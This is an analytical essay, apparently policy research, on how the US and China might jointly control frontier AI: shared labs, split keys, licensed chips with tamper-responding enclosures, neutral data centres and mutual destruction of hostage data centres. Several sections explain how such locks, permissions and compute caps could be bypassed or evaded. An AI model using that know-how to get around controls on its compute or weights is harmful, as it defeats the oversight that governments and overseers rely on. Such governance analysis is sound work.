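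Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States wouldn't accept China as one. It leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make Chinese membership easier. Countries that didn't join but stopped training frontier models would still receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade.

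This plan has the most developed form of joint custody. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. If the engineering allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model without the agreement of two thirds of them. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once it had AGI, which it might otherwise do. They would do little for China, which would have no switch and no part of the weights even as a member, so only America's allies would have a hold over American AI.

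Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a tighter alliance. His example is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and whose costs its allies share in return for different levels of access. The United States would run the AI project with allied governments and private companies, keep the computing clusters on its own soil and make the final decisions. Belfield thinks this would worry China less than a purely American project, because an American president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to go along with it. That reassurance is fairly weak if the allies have only a right to be consulted.

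*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that would leave out both the United States and China. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. These countries would pool chips, staff and data in a few core facilities and license the resulting models to members. The aim is to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI, so the project would not restrain either of the two main rivals. It would still depend on the United States at first, because in practice it would have to buy American chips.

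*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies, probably American, develop AGI and sell shares around the world. China and other strategic rivals could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks that property law is more dependable than an untried new institution, and that rich and powerful investors would defend it.

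Under Bostrom's plan, each side would hold something of the other's as a hostage. The leading AI company would place some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if Washington broke its word. The American government could in turn seize foreign investors' shares. However, a rival state would have far more trouble replacing a lost stake in the company than Washington would have replacing a few overseas data centres.

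| Proposal | Members | Site | What they share | Who decides | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state, with the US and China as possible champions | One facility on neutral ground | Benefits widely, research only among vetted staff | No rule given | Secrecy and non-compete rules for staff |
| Goldstein and Salib | US and China | No site given | Staff, ideas, a base model and inference compute | No rule given | No rule given |
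| Forethought | Nine founders including the US, with China free to join later | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Costs, profits and control of the weights | Votes by investment, 52% for the US | No rule given |
| Belfield | US, allies and companies | US | Costs and some access | US government, after consultation | Partners may withdraw |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers, without the US or China | A few core facilities | Chips, staff, data and licences | Appointed managers, under state oversight | No rule given |
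| Bostrom | Investors anywhere, including rival states | Host country, with some data centres abroad | Profits and shareholder votes | Company, under the host's laws | Sale of shares |

### The case against a joint US-China project

Belfield considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN, the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER have all brought geopolitical adversaries together, but he points out that they are mainly scientific and have no significant military use. Frontier AI, by contrast, is arguably a vital strategic asset, and he thinks inviting an adversary in would create an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft.

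Bostrom sees the same problem in any civilian project that recruits worldwide. Some staff might have diplomatic protection and could steal code or a model before anyone had made it safe to use. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the risk of working with a rival on AI safety research depends on whether the work advances dangerous capabilities, exposes sensitive information or gives the partner opportunities to do harm. A joint lab that trained frontier models would carry all three risks.

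Goldstein and Salib largely want the leaks that Belfield fears from espionage. They note that gossip at Silicon Valley parties spreads ideas between competing companies, which the companies dislike, but argue that such leaks are useful between two rivals that need to advance together. In their view, learning how the base model works would be part of a Chinese engineer's job.

The reply covers only what the two governments have agreed to share, but Chinese staff might also learn about American chip design, military uses of AI or the defences of other laboratories. The country that is ahead also has more to reveal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and the United States would give up most of it by explaining its methods.

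But a joint lab would give away less than it seems to if Chinese intelligence can already copy much of what it wants. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the security standard for stopping organised cybercriminals or disloyal insiders, let alone a capable state. He proposes tightening security sharply, with government vetting and windowless secure rooms, though he admits this would make it harder to recruit and keep researchers.

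Even an alliance of friendly states is vulnerable to spies. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and British citizen who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The political obstacles are harder to address. The Trump administration sees AI as a race between an American and a Chinese "stack" of chips and models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who wants as much of the world's AI work as possible done by American models on American hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses cooperation on a far smaller scale than a joint lab, such as limited exchanges about emerging threats and about tests for dangerous capabilities.

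Equal computing power would be an especially hard concession for the United States. Abecassis and colleagues use an estimate from October 2025 that gives the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China 231,000. To equalize their whole stocks, the United States would have to hand over the equivalent of about 424,000 chips, nearly two fifths of its total, or let China acquire about 848,000 more.

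Proponents can argue that what is politically possible changes. Forethought published its design partly in case some event suddenly changes what governments are willing to consider, and it tentatively calls its version feasible. Goldstein and Salib recall that Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev, on a walk in Geneva in 1985, whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded. Gorbachev agreed that they could. Goldstein and Salib think AI that nobody can control might have a similar effect. It might, but unlike invading aliens, AI is something the rival states are building and hope to use.

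Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China ever became willing to close their national projects in favour of a single one, they might be as willing to rely on an American company in which both held shares as on a joint lab. He concedes that states may find it easier to submit to an intergovernmental body than to a company based in a rival's country. I suspect this difference would be decisive for Beijing.

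### Votes, vetoes and deadlock

If two partners have one vote each, either can block any decision, whether the rule is consensus, a simple majority or two thirds. Weighted votes, which the International Monetary Fund uses, don't solve this, because unequal weights give one side control. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution, and expects each to lead to either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He concludes that the United States would more likely keep the decisions for itself.

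A partner can also use its veto to extract concessions on other matters. Suppose a joint lab is ready to start a training run, and each month of delay hurts the United States three times as much as China. Beijing could withhold approval until Washington made concessions on tariffs, and it could hold out longer. If delay hurt China more, Washington could do the same. A partner with a covert project might block the run without wanting any concession, since the delay would help its own programme catch up.

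The harm a deadlock does depends on whether others can keep training frontier models. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a worldwide ban on such training outside the joint project, so a deadlock would stop it everywhere. They would accept such a pause anyway if the research were not yet safe. Goldstein and Salib propose no ban, so if the two governments in their plan argued for a year, a private company or a third country could overtake the lab. Access to the lab's model would then no longer assure either government that it was at the frontier. A joint lab therefore needs either a quick way to settle disputes or a ban on frontier training by everyone else.

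*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that would only limit AI. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which would stay small so that it could respond quickly. If the two countries disagreed about changing a limit, the old one would presumably stay in force and might restrain both for some time. However, it would gradually lose its effect as researchers learned to do more with less computing power.

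Forethought's proposal deals with deadlock by giving the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, but to pass one it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Newcomers could buy up to 23% of the shares, so even if China bought them all, it would have less than the third it would need to block a major decision.

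The shutdown switches complicate this, because a founder that lost a vote might turn off the data centres. If any single founder could do so, New Zealand would have as strong a veto as the United States. Bostrom suggests a version in which data centres stop only if enough countries, for example two thirds, withhold their approval, so that no country could halt the work by itself. With only two countries, the agreement must either let one country stop the machines alone or require both to agree, and a country that wants to break the agreement will never agree to stop its own machines.

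Bostrom imagines an AI company whose shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and he might reserve the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, the other 99% carried one, and China owned a fifth of the company, all in one-vote shares, it would receive a fifth of the profits but have less than 2% of the votes. The company would rarely face deadlock, but China would have almost no say in what it built.

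Abecassis and colleagues suggest that appointed managers make daily decisions under the member states' oversight. Rivals could adopt part of this approach by agreeing on a yearly plan for a director to carry out, so that each government could hold up the work once a year instead of before every training run. They would still have to agree on the director, and a government that feared a surprise would be reluctant to let anyone start a large run without asking it first.

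### When a partner leaves

A government that withdraws from a joint lab takes its researchers home with what they have learned. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that staff sign secrecy agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to work on similar projects afterwards. Such rules may stop a scientist from joining a private company, but they are much weaker against a state, because the government that would have to prosecute the scientist may be the one ordering her to join its national programme.

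If one side left, the chips would probably stay with whoever controls the building, whatever the contract said about who paid for them. A treaty could provide for compensation, but money would be a poor substitute if new chips took a year to arrive or the departing side had stopped selling them.

It is harder to decide who keeps the model if the partnership ends, because neither country can prove that it has deleted every copy. In Goldstein and Salib's lab, each country would presumably keep a version. They could defend this as fair, since both would have the same model when they separated. But the race would then restart with both countries closer to whatever capability they feared, and the one with more chips would soon be ahead. The country that was behind when the partnership began would have gained the most from it, and the country that was ahead would know this before signing.

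Forethought's proposal divides the model's weights among the founders, so a founder that leaves cannot take the model with it, because its part is useless alone. With nine founders, the remaining members need six parts to use the model, so if four left together, the other five could not use it unless they had planned for this. If two rivals held one part each, both would lose the model as soon as either left. The loss would at least be symmetrical, and a government without a replacement at home would lose a lot by leaving.

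Most of the treaties Finke surveys, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, have rules for members that want to leave, but none lists conditions that would end the treaty altogether. If a treaty has no withdrawal rule, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a member to leave only if all parties consent, the parties intended to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The proposed joint projects that have no exit rule could therefore bind their members more tightly in law than their designers perhaps meant. In practice, a legal dispute over withdrawal may change little. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

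Finke recommends that a treaty capping the size of training runs require four months' notice to withdraw. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if an outside country suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months is a short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

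A joint lab would probably need longer notice, because the remaining partner would have to replace the chips, staff and perhaps the site it had shared. The fastest plan Finke cites for building a one-gigawatt data centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, takes 12 months. A notice period also would not stop a government from quietly spending a year building data centres at home and giving notice once they were ready.

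Overall, Finke recommends a fixed-term limit on AI development, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A joint lab could also run on fixed terms, and each renewal would give both governments a peaceful way out. But he warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse may use the last months to prepare for the race afterwards. In a joint lab, researchers might keep their best ideas to themselves as the renewal date approached.

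## How could two states share the keys to a training run or a model?

Washington and Beijing could share control of AI in two ways without sharing a laboratory. With a start key, both governments must consent before anyone starts a training run or loads a finished model onto chips. With a stop key, either government can halt a training run or a model in operation.

### Start keys and stop keys

A start key prevents surprise training runs. If the largest American data centre needs Chinese approval for every big run, officials in Beijing hear about each one before it begins and can ask what it is for. Each government can also use its veto over the other's runs to extract concessions. But a start key cannot stop a run that has already begun. Chinese officials might approve the training of a medical model and learn from a spy three weeks later that the engineers are training it on weapons research.

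A stop key would let either government halt a training run, but it would also let either one damage work that the other is doing honestly. The damage is modest during training, because engineers save copies of a half-trained model and can resume from the latest one. It is much greater if the model is already in use. A government that could switch off the models running its rival's ports and hospitals might be tempted to do so in an unrelated dispute. States will therefore probably accept stop keys on training long before they accept them on models in daily use.

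If the chips were designed to run until a stop signal arrives, whoever controls the building could cut the cable and keep running them. If they instead ran only while fresh permission kept arriving, cutting the cable would stop them, but so would an accidental break or a cyberattack on the government office that sends the permission.

A start key also works as a stop key if its approvals expire, since either government can refuse to renew. Suppose a run takes 90 days and each approval lasts 30. A government that discovers a breach on day 31, just after renewing, cannot stop the run until day 60. With daily approvals it would wait a day at most, but a one-day interruption in approvals would halt even a run that complied with the agreement.

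In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues raise the possibility of permissions that also set how fast the chips may run, though they call the idea very hypothetical. A government reluctant to shut down its rival's data centre might be willing to slow it by a tenth, and the rival could respond in kind. Small punishments are easier to carry out, so this would raise q, the chance of punishment in the hostage formula.

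A start key can also be a legal requirement to get permission before training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes requiring the coalition's approval for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP (individual calculations) and banning larger ones. Nothing in the chips would stop a government from starting a run without permission, so the other members would have to notice and respond.

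### Hiding a key in a straight line

Two states could use secret sharing to split a key between them, rather than leave it with one official in one capital. This method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret number so that each party's part is useless alone.

Suppose the secret is 7, the height of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. Washington gets the height at x = 1, which is 10, and Beijing gets the height at x = 2, which is 13. Together, they can work out that the line rises by 3 with each step, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

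By itself, Washington knows only that the line has a height of 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 9 if the line has a slope of 1, or 2 if it has a slope of 8.

This leaks some information, because if Washington knew that the slope was a positive whole number, it could conclude that the secret was below 10. Real schemes avoid this by counting around a clock with a prime number of hours. On a 17-hour clock, 0 comes after 16, and the two shares are still 10 and 13. Every secret from 0 to 16 now fits Washington's share with exactly one slope. A secret of 12 and a slope of 15, for example, make 27, which is 10 on this clock. If the slope was random, all seventeen secrets remain equally likely, so Washington has learned nothing. Real keys use a clock with about 10⁷⁷ hours, which is too many possibilities to guess.

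Whoever draws the line knows the secret, so the two governments should draw it together. Suppose Washington privately chooses the line 2 + x and Beijing privately chooses 5 + 2x. Washington keeps its line's height at x = 1, which is 3, and sends Beijing the height at x = 2, which is 4. Beijing keeps its line's height at x = 2, which is 9, and sends Washington the height at x = 1, which is 7. Washington adds 3 and 7 to get 10, and Beijing adds 4 and 9 to get 13. They now hold the same shares as before, and neither has seen the secret.

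A third party could hold the height at x = 3, which is 16, and any two of the three could then recover the secret. This protects against the loss of a share, but it also lets the third party and one rival recover the secret without the other's knowledge. Forethought's plan for nine founding states, six of which must agree before anyone can use the model, would need a curve that takes six points to determine.

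To protect a model, engineers would encrypt its weights with a long key, split the key into two shares and destroy the original key. Either government could then keep the encrypted file, and a thief who copied it could not read it. But if decryption requires both shares, losing either one would make the model unrecoverable. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about permission to run chips. If five parties must all sign, each place where a party keeps its key becomes a target, because destroying one key would prevent all future approvals.

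A start key is simpler to share than a model, because the two governments never have to combine their keys. Each government can sign its approval separately, and the chips only need to check both signatures. The numbers used for checking can be public, since nobody can forge a signature with them.

### Why a model in use is harder to protect

A chip runs a model by multiplying the model's weights by the user's data, and it normally needs both unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for the largest models. In practice, the two shares have to be combined inside a chip.

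Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing. Each chip contains its own private key and a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before it receives anything secret, the chip issues a signed statement of what software it is running. The two governments could check that the statement matches code both had reviewed, then send their shares of the decryption key, encrypted so that only this chip could read them. The chip would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights in its own memory.

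Both governments would have to trust the chip, its firmware (the basic software built into the hardware) and the security of the building. An impostor with a copy of the chip's private key could sign the same statements, faulty firmware could misreport what was running, and someone who could handle the machines while they worked might be able to read the weights. The maker vouches for the chip's identity, so Beijing would be relying on an American company if the chips were Nvidia's, and Washington would be relying on a Chinese one if they were Huawei's.

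Confidential computing was designed to protect a company's data from the firm whose computers it rents. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia did not intend the version in its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a state with ample resources.

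### Hardware that enforces a shared rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for chips that rivals could jointly control. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as requiring several states to approve any large new training run. It could also certify that training a model took less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

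If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would wipe the keys inside. They could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip permanently. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This precaution is sensible because no state would want its rival to have a stop key that could destroy chips from a distance.

The owner of the chips or a group of states could set the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest requiring a quorum of authorised parties to approve any change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues would also have the guarantee processor block the AI chip if a regular update, due every three months for instance, did not arrive. Withholding the update would be a slow way to stop a training run, because many runs could finish within three months, but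 the parties could shorten the interval.

The same hardware could give a state irrevocable access to a model. A leading state could let its model run on chips in a rival's territory, with the weights encrypted so that only those chips could use them. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy or alter it. This would suit Goldstein and Salib's plan for sharing a model better than a stop key would, because a government that expected its rival to end its access would have reason to build its own model.

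Signed licences are a simpler mechanism. A chip would run at full speed only with a current licence, and Intel already sells some ordinary processors that work similarly. To renew its licence, the chip would have to use its private key to answer a new mathematical challenge each time, so its owner couldn't collect a year's licences in advance. A late request could prompt an inspection, but AI chips break down often enough that a missed renewal would be weak evidence of cheating.

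Who issues the licences matters more than how they work. If each state licensed its own chips while the other watched, either could leave the agreement and keep all its machines running. If each licensed the other's chips, a state that left could lose computing power, but both would have to accept that a rival could switch off some of their chips. If they issued licences jointly through secret sharing, each would have a veto, and there would be no single office for an enemy to bomb or hack.

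The lock's location also matters, because the locks that rivals can most easily inspect are likely to be the easiest to bypass if one state seizes the machines. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the mechanism into new chips, fitting it to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. Harack and colleagues favour separate hardware, for example in the network equipment, which both sides could inspect and which might take only months of focused effort to develop. A lock inside the AI chip would take years to reach most data centres. But a state that seized the machines could probably rebuild a rack of chips to bypass an external lock, while a lock inside the chip might be extremely difficult to remove.

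### A building that both sides have checked

Locks on chips leave the machines in their owner's possession, but Harack and colleagues also describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" that a third country or an international institution would control. Both rivals would inspect and then monitor the building and its equipment, and normally nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device, in case someone attacked the site to steal its secrets.

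The main job of a neutral data centre would be checking models. Suppose an agreement bans models that can help design biological weapons, and China wants to show that its new model complies without giving the model to the United States. As the weights leave the chips that trained them, trusted hardware encrypts them with both a Chinese and an American key. The encrypted file goes to the neutral data centre, where the machines can open it and run American tests. The tests are secret too, and only the results come out. If the model passes, the Americans hand over their key, and China can use its model without the Americans ever seeing the weights.

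Until then, the model is very close to Williamson's ideal hostage, because the United States can withhold its key but can't read the file, and China has no readable backup. If the two governments fell out, China would lose the money and time it had spent on training.

The neutral site could also be large enough to train models. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two states might gradually move more of their chips there, in step, so that each would lose more by leaving as the arrangement grew. Inspectors could run their checks next to the training, and no model would have to cross a border.

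They think construction could begin immediately, but the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and this site would have to keep secrets from the two states that helped build it. Disconnecting it from all networks would help, but the monitoring systems have to send reports outside, and any channel they use could also carry stolen data.

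Human assessors could judge cases that automatic tests cannot settle, but nobody can erase their memories afterward. Harack and colleagues imagine an assessor reporting only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance. In the most sensitive cases, the assessor might then have to live in isolation for years. They consider this unworkable in most situations.

### Hidden functions in a shared chip

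Arms-control inspectors have long worried about hidden functions in shared equipment. An instrument that confirms a container holds a warhead must measure secret details but report only yes or no. The host worries that the instrument records more than it shows, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to report yes. In decades of negotiations, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted.

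An AI chip is far harder to check than a warhead detector. It has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so inspectors would learn little about one chip by dismantling another. Watching the factory might work better, but the leading chipmakers would resist showing a rival state how they make their products.

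If American engineers designed the licensing system that locks the chips, Chinese officials would have to wonder whether it contained a secret way to shut down Chinese chips in a war, a fear that inspection equipment does not raise. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend that the two sides design the shared parts together and in the open, with each justifying every choice so that any unjustified one stands out.

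If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Each side could also supply one layer of a double outer enclosure. Aarne and Petrie expect this to cost perhaps 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%.

Two processors would protect a start key well, because a hidden function in one could not start a forbidden run unless the other approved it too. But if either processor can lock the device by disagreeing, either manufacturer can build in a hidden stop key that makes its processor disagree. A state that accepts this design should therefore assume that its rival can halt the chips, whatever the treaty's rules on stopping them.

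Random checks also protect better against forbidden training than against model theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 63%. With 10,000, it would be above 99.99%. A forbidden training project would require tampering with many devices, so the checks would probably catch it if the tests could recognise the tampering. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, and the chance that the sample includes it is one in a thousand.

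### What exists in late 2026

| Part | Stage | What two rival states would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing and digital signatures | In everyday use | Safe places to keep the shares |
| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale | Protection against a state that holds the chip |
| Signed licences | On sale for some ordinary processors, designs for AI chips | A licence office or shared key that both accept |
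| Tamper-responding enclosures | In use for over 20 years around small security chips | A version for AI chips that a state cannot defeat |
| Guarantee processors | Designs | A working device that both sides trust |
| Mutually verified data centre | Proposal | Answers to the security problems |
| Approval rule for training runs | Draft treaty text | Governments willing to sign |

The guarantee processor is the most important missing part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described the whole flexHEG system as conceptual and recommended working on simpler licensing in parallel. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, there seems to be no public account of a finished one. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenMined project that used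 confidential computing for a cooperative evaluation of AI, which is perhaps the closest thing to a prototype of joint checking. It is still far from a building that both the American and Chinese governments trust.

### Possession, old copies and other chips

If a partner seized a shared site and the enclosures held, the chips would work only until their permission ran out. That could take up to three months if permission were renewed quarterly, or up to a day if it were renewed daily. The weights are more exposed than the chips, because the captor needs to break into only one device that holds the decrypted model. Wiping the memory would prevent this, but only if the guards or sensors triggered the wipe before soldiers broke into a device.

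Two-key control also can't secure copies made before it began, and neither government could prove that it had kept none. A model is in joint custody only if the hardware has encrypted it since training. Even then, someone who can query the model enough may be able to train an imitation on its answers, so the two governments would have to limit how much each could use it.

Shared keys are weakest against models that a state trains elsewhere. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A state that hid 1,000 of them and ran them at half that speed would reach the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. Those 1,000 chips are less than half a percent of the 231,000 H100 equivalents attributed to China in the October 2025 estimate. A run a hundred times larger, which is closer to the scale of the leading models, would take the same chips more than six years.

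Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a perfect system covered 80% of its rival's chips. In China's case, the remaining 20% would be about 46,000 H100 equivalents, which could finish the larger run in about 50 days. Those chips could be spread across nine or ten sites, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

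## Would placing data centres where the rival can destroy them keep an agreement in force?

Two governments could hold each other's AI hostage without sharing buildings or keys if each kept its own data centres, staff and models but put the data centres where the other could destroy them. The fullest plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, explained and defended it that month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

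In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this deal but doesn't predict it, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

Under the deal, governments hold back dangerous new algorithms, but companies keep building data centres. The extra chips make the world richer and let engineers choose kinds of AI that are easier to understand but need more computing. They would also make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. Tom Davidson works through the scenario's own figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which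 AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, by about five times. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues want the chips built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal ends, a mechanism they call mutually assured compute destruction.

### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's forces would be just across the border from the other's sites and could march in if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy their own chips before the soldiers arrived, so nobody would end up with the machines.

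Each chip would also have a kill switch that stopped it working unless the rival country kept sending it a code. Kokotajlo thinks either method might be enough alone but recommends both, because governments may suspect that somebody can hack the codes, while soldiers at the gate are harder to fool. Some people he consulted thought the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia. Others thought politicians would never trust a self-destruct mechanism and would find troops more acceptable.

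Davidson describes moving nearly all American data centres to Mongolia, while Kokotajlo mentions only those built after the deal. The difference would matter little after a few years, because chips from before the deal would be about 1% of the total by 2033.

Kokotajlo describes destruction as a last resort and doesn't tie it to a list of offences. A country might resort to it if its rival started an intelligence explosion and ignored every protest, or stopped letting others see what its data centres were doing. A war over Taiwan might also end the deal and lead to the destruction of the data centres. He doesn't want anyone to destroy chips over a tariff, and he relies on deterrence to prevent that, since a country that destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own.

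Each side would keep a reserve of chips out of its rival's reach, roughly equal to what it had before the deal. By Davidson's figures, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 before any destruction, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. The United States holds 80% of the reserves, China 8% and everyone else 12%. If total computing power has grown 10,000-fold since the deal, the destruction would leave the United States with about 1/4,400 of its computing power and China with about 1/25,000. The American advantage would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

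### A hostage that stays at work

The American data centres in Mongolia would be close to the kind of hostage that Williamson recommended, because China would get only rubble by attacking them. Unlike a princess held hostage at a foreign court, they would also keep earning money for their owner while China had the power to destroy them.

The arrangement depends on the staff destroying the chips before Chinese soldiers capture them. If the staff failed, the kill switches would not help, because an American chip in Mongolia runs on codes that China issues. Soldiers who captured it intact could run it. Requiring an American code as well would fix this, provided that the lock survived a prolonged attack by Chinese engineers.

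A state might also gain from mutual destruction if its rival's loss matters more to it than its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's does. Beijing could then start a round of mutual destruction, lose less than Washington and come out ahead. On Davidson's figures, the United States might instead be the one tempted, since losing everything but the reserves would restore a tenfold lead over China. The hostage exchange is safe only while each government expects that losing the chips would leave it worse off, both in absolute terms and relative to the other.

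The agreement would also be harder for China to accept. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the view that Beijing might accept equality with the United States in AI but would not sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. He thinks that if this is right, there is probably no bargain both countries would take, though he notes that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. China's larger share of the chips during the deal would be some inducement, but because its share would be tiny if the deal collapsed, it would have reason to fear a collapse and perhaps to tolerate American cheating rather than cause one.

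### What deliberate exposure adds to the threat of sabotage

Rival states may already be able to hold each other's AI projects hostage without signing anything. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might quietly corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think data centres are easy enough to sabotage that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

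MAIM needs no willing host country and no treaty from which a government could withdraw, but its targets are on the rival's own soil. Kokotajlo gives the example of a data centre in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. He thinks that if China had to hit it with missiles, the exchange could easily grow into a world war. Soldiers crossing into a compound in the Mongolian steppe would still cause a terrible crisis, but without killing people in the suburbs of a capital.

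Moving the data centres also makes the threat easier to carry out. A state that relies on sabotage has to find the right building and get through its defences, and the owner can bury it, guard it or spread the work among several sites. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, which calls the MAIM framework unrealistic, warns that the AI race increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first, and proposes making systems harder to destroy. That is sensible for a state that fears attack, but under Plan A every improvement in a site's defences would reduce the rival's power to punish a breach.

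A saboteur also has to guess what a rival is doing. Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods and the logs of their research data centres more or less as the work happened, while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, who might miss a forbidden project or accept a clever explanation for it. Rival companies would also read the logs, and they would have the skill to spot a dangerous experiment and a motive to report it.

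Under both arrangements, a breach may be hard to recognise. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other can detect it. The sign of a dangerous turn in AI would be more like a panel of experts disagreeing about whether missiles had been launched. Publishing the logs gives the experts better evidence but doesn't ensure that they agree.

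### Would a government destroy the data centres?

Davidson worries most that a government would discover a clear breach and still do nothing. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would attack it in return. By the same reasoning, if the United States broke the agreement, China would not destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy the Chinese ones.

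Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing its own data centres would be a harm of 30 to China, on a scale where complete subjection to the United States would be 100. If destroying the American data centres meant losing its own but was certain to remove the danger of subjection, China should do it once it put the chance of subjection above 30%. If the United States had already copied its new model's weights to a safe place, so that destruction would remove the danger only half the time, the threshold would be 60%. If China's economy had also come to depend more heavily on AI, so that losing its data centres would be a harm of 60, destruction would not be worthwhile even if subjection was otherwise certain.

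The two hostages grow in value together, which makes a government less willing to punish. The chance of punishment, q, therefore falls as the hostage's value, H, rises, although the hostage formula treats H and q as independent. This falling chance of punishment is a serious defect in a plan under which AI takes over most of the economy.

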